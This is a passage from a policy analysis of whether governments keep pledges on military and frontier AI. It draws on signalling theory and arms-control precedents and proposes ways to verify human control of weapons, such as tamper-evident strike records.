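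In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon treats as a puzzle for the theory. There is some evidence that politicians respond to costly signals much as the theory predicts. In a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), both kinds of signal affected how resolute members of Israel's parliament thought a state was. However, how credible the members found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy. The same pledge may therefore reassure some governments more than others.

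With most AI pledges, a government gives up almost nothing by endorsing the declaration, and few voters would punish it for a loose reading of "appropriate" human judgment. A law constrains a government more, because repealing it usually takes a public vote in parliament.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses a formal model to show why the burden of joining an institution must be neither too light nor too heavy if joining is to reveal whether a state is reliable. In the model, one state decides whether to join, and another then decides whether to cooperate with it without knowing whether it is reliable. If joining carries no burden, reliable and unreliable states both join, and the other state learns nothing. If the burden is very heavy, even reliable states stay out. The decision to join separates the two types only if the burden is greater than what an unreliable state could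 gain by joining and then cheating, but smaller than what a reliable state gains from cooperation.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference the price can make. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be "willing", meaning that it will keep a pledge even when this is inconvenient, or "unwilling". Signing is cheap, so 95 per cent of willing states and 85 per cent of unwilling states sign. The probability that a state that has signed is willing is then:

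(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.53

The signature has raised the observer's belief that the state is willing from 50 to only 53 per cent. Unwilling states have more reason to refuse inspections, because inspectors might catch them. If 80 per cent of willing states would accept inspections but only 20 per cent of unwilling ones would, the same formula raises the observer's belief from 50 to 80 per cent for a state that accepts.

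| What the state does | Share of willing states that do this | Share of unwilling states that do this | Probability that the state is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Refuses to sign | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Accepts inspections | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Refuses inspections | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two shares, not on how many states sign. When nearly every state signs, an observer learns much more from a refusal than from a signature. A refusal still doesn't prove bad intentions, because a willing state may dislike the wording or the forum.

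Whether 53 per cent is enough depends on what the observer stands to gain and lose. In Martin's model, a state should cooperate if the probability that its partner is reliable is greater than *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*), where *b* is the gain from successful cooperation and *d* is the loss from being cheated. If the loss is three times the gain, the probability must exceed 75 per cent. In the example, it exceeds this threshold for a state that accepts inspections but not for one that only signs.

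Rivals start from greater distrust. If the observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the state is willing to keep its pledge, a signature raises that to 22 per cent and accepting inspections raises it to 50 per cent, which is still too low. The observer would then have to wait for the inspectors' findings.

### The case for patience

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that no one can measure how well states comply in general. They ask how a statistician should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The G7 averages have a similar weakness, because full marks for quantum investment can offset a failure on a more important subject.

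Some scholars assume that states tend to keep their agreements, for three reasons. Governments have little time to reassess whether each rule is worth following, so officials normally follow the existing one. Long negotiations also change what a government sees as its interest. And officials generally accept that they ought to obey the law. This last reason is weaker for non-binding pledges, but the first applies to them too. Once a ministry has written a pledge into its rulebook, staff follow it by habit, and anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it.

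Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely fall short of their agreements deliberately. They point instead to unclear wording, lack of capacity, and the time an agreement takes to produce social and economic changes. They also show how a government can act in good faith without being able to prove it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration was developing a missile defence system in space, while a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted tests of its components. A legal unit in the Pentagon checked every planned test against detailed internal rules and, in their account, applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. The Pentagon may be reviewing autonomous weapons just as carefully today, but outsiders would be equally unable to tell.

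Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but it needs laws, experts and money to control what private companies do. So lack of capacity may excuse a government that is slow to test frontier models, but not one that fields a weapon it promised to forgo.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, defend loose agreements in their own right. They define hard law as binding, precise law that a third party has the authority to interpret. Soft law relaxes at least one of these features. It is easier to achieve, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps states cope with uncertainty. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, also count uncertainty about future rules among the reasons for choosing soft law. Uncertainty is a strong reason to choose it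 for AI, because a detailed treaty written in 2023 would probably have fitted the models of 2026 badly.

Loose agreements can also lead to firmer ones. Chayes and Chayes write that a weak compromise may begin "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Frontier AI offers some support for this, as California and the EU have turned practices that companies promised voluntarily in Seoul into legal duties. The record on weapons is less encouraging. Seven years after adopting their guiding principles, the CCW's parties have more detailed elements but have agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which may not be binding.

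Downs and colleagues accept that agreements can become deeper over time, but argue that enforcement must then grow too. They cite world trade, where a government that lost a dispute could once block the ruling against it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization, they also made rulings take effect automatically unless every member rejected them. If AI pledges follow this path, the sign of progress will be governments accepting more outside scrutiny as their promises become more demanding.

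### Which explanation fits which gap

The theory of shallow promises explains narrow definitions best. China's list of five features is fairly clear, so neither ambiguity nor a lack of capacity explains why it covers so little. China would probably keep its promise if the ban came into force, so the promise is believable but of little value to other states. Chayes and Chayes themselves describe officials who design an activity to comply with the letter of a rule and leave others to argue about its spirit.

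Leaving a field out of a pledge is easier to defend as a step towards firmer rules, because omitting armed forces probably brought more states into the Bletchley Declaration. But this defence weakens the longer the exclusion lasts, and three years after the declaration the summit process has still not taken up military AI.

A state that complies only in form with a pledge of human control can most plausibly blame ambiguity, since such pledges rarely explain what an officer must check. Other governments can test this excuse by proposing clearer wording. A state that misunderstood a vague standard has little reason to oppose a clearer one, though it may object that some attacks leave no time for a long check. If it also rejects a text with exceptions for such emergencies, the excuse becomes much less plausible. Lack of staff is a weaker excuse when commanders set the pace of attacks, because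 they could attack fewer targets and examine each one for longer.

Lack of political will explains the lapse on thresholds better than limited capacity does, though capacity explains part of it. Measuring when a model becomes dangerous is difficult, and the ministers had less than nine months. But if the delay had been purely technical, governments should have produced proposals late. Instead, they dropped the task at two summits in a row, while companies and a Chinese laboratory published thresholds of their own.

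Neither theory explains much about reversals after an election. When President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order, it showed that other states should not rely on an American policy that a president can end with one signature, but not that the Biden administration had been insincere. Britain's retreat from its promised AI law is worse for the original promise's credibility, because the party that made it was still in office.

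Well-documented conduct that contradicts a pledge would damage its credibility most. The public record contains few such contradictions, as Downs and colleagues would expect when pledges require little. The best candidate involves Israel's statement that its analysts examine every target independently, but the evidence against that statement remains disputed. The statement is unusually specific, and a vaguer one would have been almost impossible to contradict.

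Counting contradictions between pledges and conduct can penalise governments for making specific pledges. Suppose one army promises to spend ten minutes reviewing every target and does so in eight cases out of ten. Another promises "appropriate" review and spends a few seconds on each. Critics can easily prove that the first army breaks its promise, yet it probably protects civilians better. Before treating a gap as a sign of bad faith, an analyst should ask how much the pledge required and how much of that the state delivered.

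### Limits of inference

Few states both build advanced military AI and leave enough evidence for outsiders to study. The gaps between these states' pledges and their conduct are also connected. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 led to the revoked executive order, the American refusal to endorse the Paris statement and the new votes in the General Assembly. Counting these as three separate findings about how states treat AI pledges would exaggerate the evidence.

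The known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists investigate a strike that kills schoolchildren, not the thousands of reviews in which an officer correctly rejected a target. This makes human control look worse than it may usually be. Governments also tend to make promises that are easy to keep, which makes pledges look more reliable than they are. There is no reason to think that these two biases cancel out.

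In a closed country, the absence of known violations can be almost worthless as evidence of whether the state is willing to keep its pledge. Suppose, in another invented example, that 10 per cent of willing states and 30 per cent of unwilling states seriously violate a pledge in a given period. If outsiders discover every violation, a clean record raises the probability that a state is willing from 50 to 56 per cent. If they discover only one violation in ten, a clean record raises it to only 50.5 per cent.

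The hardest problem is that nobody knows what states would have done without their pledges. Researchers can look for a change in the trend after a pledge, but a state may have changed its policy beforehand to sign, or for reasons that also led it to sign. They can compare states that signed with states that refused, but the two groups differ in other ways, and researchers cannot assign governments to them at random. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. Governments could publish similar reports on their pledges.

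The most convincing evidence would be a decision in which officials gave up something they wanted because of a pledge. Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when State Department lawyers argued that the United States needed the approval of the Organization of American States before it used force. Chayes and Chayes believe this advice contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, though it did not determine it. Historians can study that influence because participants later described the discussions. No public account yet shows an AI pledge stopping a weapons programme or changing an attack. The pledges may have been too weak to have such an effect, or the relevant papers may still be secret.

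## Turning a pledge into something that can be checked

Outsiders would depend less on leaks and old government papers if states wrote pledges that someone could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that effective verification could also help bring about agreements. But nobody can verify compliance without a rule to check it against, and most AI pledges do not contain one.

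### From words to a rule

A pledge needs six elements before anyone can verify and enforce it:

- an object: the weapons, models or activities it covers
- a limit: what the state must do, or must not do, with them
- a trace: something observable that differs between compliance and violation
- a source of data: someone who can record the trace and whom other states can trust
- a judge: a body that decides whether the data show a violation
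- a consequence: what other states do about it

Nuclear safeguards have all six. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons may not turn materials such as plutonium into bombs. Plutonium has weight and gives off radiation, so it leaves a trace. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check operators' records against their own measurements and count 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The agency's board judges the findings and can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

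Two AI pledges lack much of what would be needed to check them. In the UK government's Bletchley statement on safety testing, participants acknowledged that it is critical for the risks of new models to be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". President Xi's 2023 initiative calls on countries to ensure that military AI "is always under human control".

| Step | New models "rigorously assessed" | Military AI "always under human control" |
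|---|---|---|
| Object | Unclear whether an update counts, or a model that only the company's own staff use | Could mean a missile or a program that orders spare parts |
| Limit | No list of tests and no pass mark | "Always" is strict, but "control" could mean approving each target or only switching the weapon on |
| Trace | Test records and a release date | Logs of what the operator saw and did, if the system keeps them |
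| Source of data | The developer | The armed force that used the weapon |
| Judge | None | None |
| Consequence | None | None |

The Bletchley sentence fails mainly because it sets no clear limit. A company could test a model for one afternoon, find that it helps people make nerve agents, and release it anyway. It would have assessed the risk, and nobody could show that the assessment was not "rigorous". The declaration itself, as published by the UK government, is no firmer and asks companies only for "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "increased transparency". The trace that compliance would leave is more promising, because a public release has a date and tests leave records.

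Governments could make such a pledge checkable by writing it as specific rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) translates broad goals into rules about models, data and code. For example, a government could require tests each time a developer has used a set amount of additional computation in training, and forbid wide deployment while a model poses unmanageable risks. A checkable promise might read: "No company on our territory will release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until our national institute has run the agreed tests and published the results, and a company that does so will pay a fine." An outsider could then check whether the results were published before the model was released. The rule might still miss its purpose, because a model below the computation limit can also be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat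 choosing rules that serve a policy goal as a separate, unsolved problem.

The sentence on human control is harder to repair because both the limit and the trace are weak. A missile looks the same whether or not an officer studied its target. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI that experts would generally accept. A checkable pledge of human control would have to name the weapons it covers, set out what an officer must see before approving an attack, and require a record that the armed force cannot secretly alter.

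Even when a rule is clear and the data are good, someone has to act on the findings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical means of checking, and examines only the last of these. Baker and colleagues also concentrate on detection and treat enforcement only briefly. This division of labour is reasonable and has a precedent, since the IAEA investigates while states decide on sanctions. However, it means that research on verifying AI agreements covers how to detect violations in more detail than how to respond to them.

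### Which gaps checking can address

Verification compares conduct with a text, so it can only expose a gap that the text makes visible.

| Kind of gap | What a check could find | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Conduct that breaks a stated limit | Detection and a penalty |
| Formal compliance | How long officers looked, what they saw and how often they refused | A stated standard of review, then detection |
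| Lapse | A missed date | A task with a deadline and a public report on it |
| Narrow definition | Nothing, because the state complies | A broader definition |
| Excluded field | Nothing, because the pledge does not apply | A text that covers the field |
| Reversal | Nothing new, because the government announces it | Laws that are hard to repeal, and notice periods before withdrawal |

Inspection can even make a narrow definition more harmful. If inspectors examined a Chinese drone swarm under China's proposed ban, they would probably certify that it complied, which would reassure people who had expected the ban to cover such weapons. Diplomats therefore need to settle what a pledge covers before they discuss inspection.

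A lapse is the easiest kind of gap to expose. Anyone could see, without access to a secret site, that the governments at the Paris summit had no joint proposal on thresholds for severe risk. They had a deadline but no duty to explain why they missed it. Requiring a short public report would have created that duty.

Open reversals are just as visible but harder to remedy. In 2023, Russia publicly suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors can warn that a state is preparing to leave an agreement, but they cannot stop it from leaving.

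### How much checking is enough

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. Suppose each check independently has a probability *p* of catching a given violation. All *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If twelve monthly checks each have a 10 per cent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in this discussion of detection, deterrence and false alarms.

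The calculation fails if one trick defeats every check. If a state keeps its prohibited drones in a building that inspectors may never enter, twelve visits are no more likely to find them than one. Baker and colleagues add that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 72 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 15 per cent at secret ones, a careful violator will use a secret site and face a 15 per cent risk of being caught.

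Violators can also exploit the timing of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. Once the inspector has used the last one, cheating is safe. Such games typically have an equilibrium in which both sides act partly at random, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013). In practice, this favours surprise visits over a published timetable.

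Detection deters a state only if the expected penalty exceeds what it could gain:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose cheating is worth 10 units to a state and the chance of detection is 72 per cent. A penalty of 12 is too small to deter it, because the expected penalty is only 8.6 (0.72 × 12). A penalty of 15 is enough, because it raises the expected penalty to 10.8. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter the state. A government that breaks an AI pledge usually risks little more than criticism, so inspection alone will not deter cheating on most of these pledges when the gain is large.

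*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an imagined pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 units to each country, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. A country caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival resumes the race. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over keeping the pause, while being caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than if it had cheated successfully. A detection probability of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 per cent, is just enough to deter cheating.

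The figure is low, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. The low figure is adequate only if leaders weigh risks as the model assumes, and a leader who overestimates the gains from cheating may not.

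Cheating also has to be discovered early enough to respond to. At the start of Gan's pause, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the stronger one. A year later it would need only 8.6 months, because both countries' computing power would have kept growing. A stronger country that takes ten months to discover the cheating could respond in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

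The penalty is often the least certain term in the formula. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on opponents' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after others have stopped. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible even in tense times and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Both may be right, since an agreement can survive a violation and still be useful. But a state that expects its rivals to overlook cheating will give the penalty less weight.

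### False alarms

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate test mostly accuses the innocent. Suppose inspectors test 200 sites, of which 2 break the rules. The test catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites. On average the inspectors get:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct alarms
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms

Only 1.8 of the 11.7 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. A government that publicly accused a rival after one such alarm would usually be wrong.

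A second test of the flagged sites reduces false alarms. If it is independent and equally accurate, about 77 per cent of the sites that fail both tests are real violators. However, the chance of catching any one violator falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes detecting nuclear warheads in orbit with a stricter first test, which has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, followed by a closer inspection to resolve the remaining alarms. If the first test in the 200-site example had that false-alarm rate and the same 90 per cent sensitivity, about 90 per cent of its alarms would be correct even before the closer inspection.

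A strict cap on false alarms can create a loophole. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines a way to check submarine reactors from outside while keeping false alarms below 5 per cent. The inspected country can choose an arrangement that forces inspectors to set a high alarm threshold, which makes them less likely to detect a real diversion of nuclear material.

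Judges therefore need options between ignoring an alarm and punishing a state. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, and then seek more intrusive access. In an emergency, they could demand a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. But if a pledge uses a term with no agreed meaning, such as "control", a second inspection will produce more data without making the verdict any clearer.

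### Inspections that reveal too much

A state may refuse inspectors even if it is keeping its word. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection must reveal enough to show whether a state is secretly arming, but it may also show an adversary where that state is weak. Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it, and a deal must satisfy both:

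- Transparency: the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state would not try it.
- Security: the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal.

A deal is possible if, and only if, the least inspection that satisfies the first condition is still safe under the second. In the model, monitoring never has to be perfect, and the two states could always reach a deal if there were no security problem.

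Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. He had reason to fear this, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may also presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, but Iraq shows that this presumption can be badly wrong.

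The missile talks of the 1980s show how better design can ease the problem. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own secret sites. In later talks it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Both sides judged this safe enough. Some violations could still have been hidden, but the two governments did not need perfect detection.

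In the 1920s, naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see such large ships during the years they took to build. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, since factories could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with cases from three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of military spending over the past two centuries. The cases show convincingly that governments worried about exposure, but not how often this worry was decisive. Their model also treats the cost of running inspections as negligible, whereas in Gan's model that cost can end an agreement. Gan's model leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. A real agreement on AI would face both the cost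 of inspections and the risk to secrets.

The theory suggests that AI weapons will be harder to inspect than large AI data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and kept at military sites. Targeting software has all these features. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to restrain a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. A large data centre also has civilian uses, but it is conspicuous and often belongs to a company, so inspecting it need not expose an army's plans.

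A third party could in principle inspect everything and report only whether the state complied. But it is hard to find one that both sides trust, and the CIA's penetration of the inspections in Iraq gave governments a lasting reason for doubt. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by the New Books Network, finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

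### Four arms control precedents

Nuclear safeguards show the difference between checking what a state declares and finding what it hides. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material while secretly working on a bomb. The agency now checks that states' declarations are complete as well as correct, and since 1997 states have been able to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments accepted this unusual intrusion because they considered the danger of nuclear war unacceptable. It assumes that states negotiating limits on AI would see the risk in similar terms, but the pledges governments have made so far give little sign that they do.

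The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for routine inspections of declared sites. It also lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory at short notice, and the treaty body's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No party has ever demanded one. In 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection. A government that demands one risks finding nothing and inviting a demand in return. The power may still deter some cheating, although nobody can measure how much. Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared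 include challenge inspections, so the success of those six would depend partly on governments' willingness to request them.

**The Biological Weapons Convention** has been legally binding since 1975 but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets, so in their view the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. The parties are supposed to submit annual reports as a confidence-building measure, but many do not. The convention is the closest precedent to today's AI pledges, although those pledges are not legally binding.

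**The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe**, signed in 1990, was much easier to check because it limited tanks, artillery and three other kinds of heavy equipment. Each of the two Cold War alliances was allowed up to 20,000 tanks. States exchanged detailed figures every year, and inspectors visited bases to count. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to its navy and argued that the treaty no longer covered their equipment. The other parties knew where the tanks were, so the dispute was about definitions, and the Soviet Union gave way in 1991.

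Russia stopped taking part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several abandoned agreements that had made East-West competition more stable and predictable. Inspectors could count tanks because tanks are large and easy to recognise, but a count would not have shown whether software inside a tank could choose its own targets.

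## Checking how armed forces use AI

The same drone can fly under a pilot's control or pick its own targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered a weapon that can already find, track and rank targets and waits only for a "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. An army could secretly prepare that option while declaring that people control the weapon, and inspectors who examined it would not know whether it could operate autonomously the next day.

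An armed vehicle's appearance is of limited help in determining whether a person controls it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, noted that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link presumably operates by itself, but that having a link does not prove a person is in charge. Inspecting the software may not resolve this either, because even well-documented code is hard to interpret and a state can obscure or encrypt it.

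Targeting-support software such as Maven or Lavender runs on computers inside a headquarters and has no outward sign. Nobody outside can tell whether an officer spends 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a target.

Two physicists, Gubrud and Altmann, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, they proposed that a state instead show, after a suspicious attack, that a person had controlled the weapon. They also expected powerful autonomous weapons to require large development and test programmes, which would be hard to hide. That is still plausible for a swarm that hunts warships, but less so for small drones, which can run image-recognition software on a commercial computing module.

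### Declarations of weapons and doctrine

In a declaration, a state lists its weapons and the doctrine for using them. Other governments and researchers compare the declaration with what they see in contracts, at arms fairs and on battlefields, and ask about any discrepancies. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions work partly this way. Their parties report on the banned weapons they are eliminating, and non-governmental organisations run a monitor that Gubrud and Altmann call the treaties' de facto verification mechanism.

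A state can leave a weapon off its list or adopt a definition that excludes it. The expert group's 2026 definition makes such exclusions harder, but it also makes the list harder to write. Sari concludes in EJIL: Talk! that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of parts in a military network counts as an autonomous weapon, because the parts can combine differently in each attack. Lundgren and Wood add that even systems designed to attack only equipment may count, because falling debris can kill people.

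A useful form would therefore avoid the label "autonomous weapon" and ask about specific functions, such as whether the weapon can select a target after launch and from which classes, whether an operator can recall it, and who may change its mode. In 2017 Britain could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons under its own definition, but it could not truthfully have denied owning a missile that could search an area and choose a vehicle, because Brimstone could do both. China could still answer such a form without giving up any weapon, but other governments would see how little its proposed ban covers.

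### Exchanging legal weapons reviews

A legal weapons review produces a file on what a weapon does, how engineers tested it and when its use would be lawful. If governments exchanged these files, foreign lawyers could see whether the reviewers had considered the autonomous mode or only the piloted one. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for transparency in reviews of robotic weapons as early as 2013, as Blanchard and Goussac recount.

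Governments have so far preferred to exchange information about their procedures for reviewing weapons. Experts from several countries have met since 2023 to compare how they conduct these reviews, and in March 2025 they presented their national practices, including those for autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, encourages this kind of voluntary exchange, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions". However, a government can describe an excellent procedure without revealing whether it has ever rejected a weapon.

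States could go further by publishing a one-page summary of each review, with the type of weapon, the modes the lawyers examined, the conditions they set and the date. The summary could include a digital fingerprint of the software, so that investigators could later check whether the army had used the version its lawyers approved. A software update can change how a weapon selects targets without changing its appearance. The December draft also called for a new review after modifications that significantly affect target selection.

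Even a published review would still be the state's own work, and it would normally leave out targeting-support software.

### Test observation and incident hotlines

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They think governments could use confidence-building measures sooner. One such measure is letting foreign officers watch a test, as European armies have let them watch large exercises.

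If China invited observers to a trial of the Jiutian's drones, the crew could launch a swarm, recall it halfway, cut the radio link and place civilian lorries among the targets. The observers could confirm that the recall function works and count the drones' mistakes. But a trial cannot show that the software has no hidden mode, or that soldiers would use the recall function in a war. China would also choose the terrain, the weather and the jamming.

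Common test conditions would make it harder to stage an easy demonstration. In 2025, Brazil submitted a paper to the expert group on using a standard from IEEE, a professional association for engineers, as a building block for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

If a drone crossed a border and attacked by mistake, its owner could use a hotline to tell the other side's headquarters within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack. The other side would have to judge whether to believe this, since a state that had attacked deliberately could also blame its software. A hotline also doesn't help if the other side won't answer, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline may prevent retaliation for an accident,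 but it reveals little about whether a state keeps its pledges.

### A tamper-evident record of one strike

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal is the most developed attempt to check human control directly. Suppose an army uses an armed drone to fire a missile at a lorry. The times below are invented, but the steps follow their design:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that contain their personal codes.
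2. The console saves what the operator sees. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls.
3. At 14:03:07 the operator selects the lorry and gives the order to fire.
4. The console sets aside the data from just before and during the order as the record of the attack. An attached recorder, the "glass box", computes a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash with the time. Its design is public, so every party can study how it works.
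5. The console's box sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the drone.
6. At 14:03:09 the drone's box detects the launch. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
7. The army keeps the full records. Inspectors from a treaty organisation later visit, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times.
8. Witnesses claim months later that no person chose the lorry. The organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the result with its own copy.

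If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since 14:03:07. If the drone's box also holds the console's code, the two were in contact around the time of the order. Together with the two-second interval, these matches are good evidence that a person's command caused the launch. If the drone had fired at 14:03:05, or if its box held no matching code, the army would have to explain why. The boxes' clocks would need to agree to well within two seconds, or the records could wrongly implicate the army.

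The record would not prove any of the following:

- **Who gave the order.** Soldiers can lend each other keys. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to tie a command to a particular person.
- **That the operator thought about it.** The record shows what was on the screen and for how long, provided it begins early enough, but not whether the operator understood it.
- **That the information was correct.** A hash protects a record from later changes, but not from errors or fake data that were there from the start.
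- **What happened after launch.** If the weapon lost the lorry and struck a bus, the order would still look valid. A one-way attack drone also destroys its own glass box when it explodes.
- **That the army registered every weapon.** A secret drone without a box leaves no record.

The design records attacks but not refusals. An outsider needs both to calculate how often operators reject a target, so the console should also seal a record each time an operator examines a target and decides not to fire.

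The number of drones is another obstacle. Ukraine planned to buy more than 12,000 a day in 2025, and no organisation could inspect a box on each of them. Inspectors could more easily check the pilots' consoles, which survive the attack and are used for many flights. But then nothing on the drone would confirm when it was launched or which console sent the command.

### Records for targeting-support software

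The console record starts too late for software such as Lavender, because the important decision may have come days earlier, when a name or building went onto a list. The record would have to start with that entry and cover every later check, including how long the file stayed open.

An investigator could have used such records to check the disputed 20-second figure for Lavender and to answer most of the open questions about how the school at Minab became a target. The system would be easier to install than one on a drone, because the computers stay in the headquarters. But the files may identify informants or reveal which telephones an intelligence agency can intercept, so an army would be much less willing to share them than a video of a lorry.

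Besides record-keeping, Gubrud and Altmann proposed requiring commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to judge an attack "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, this would forbid officers to rely on Maven, Lavender, or even much ordinary radar, which processes its signals before anyone sees them. Requiring an independent check of the software's result would be more practical, and Israel says its analysts already perform one.

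### Investigating strikes and examining captured weapons

Investigators can often use wreckage, videos, satellite images and witnesses' accounts to establish what hit a building and who fired it, without the attacker's help. Journalists have got roughly this far with the Minab strike. To find out why officers chose the target, they need the attacker's files, which journalists can seldom obtain.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, established in 1991 under Additional Protocol I, is an official body for such work. It can investigate only if the states concerned have accepted its authority or consent to the inquiry. Its first case came in 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, and Russia withdrew its acceptance of the commission's authority in 2019. A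 commission that could also demand sealed attack records would find out more, but the states that use these weapons most are the least likely to let it investigate.

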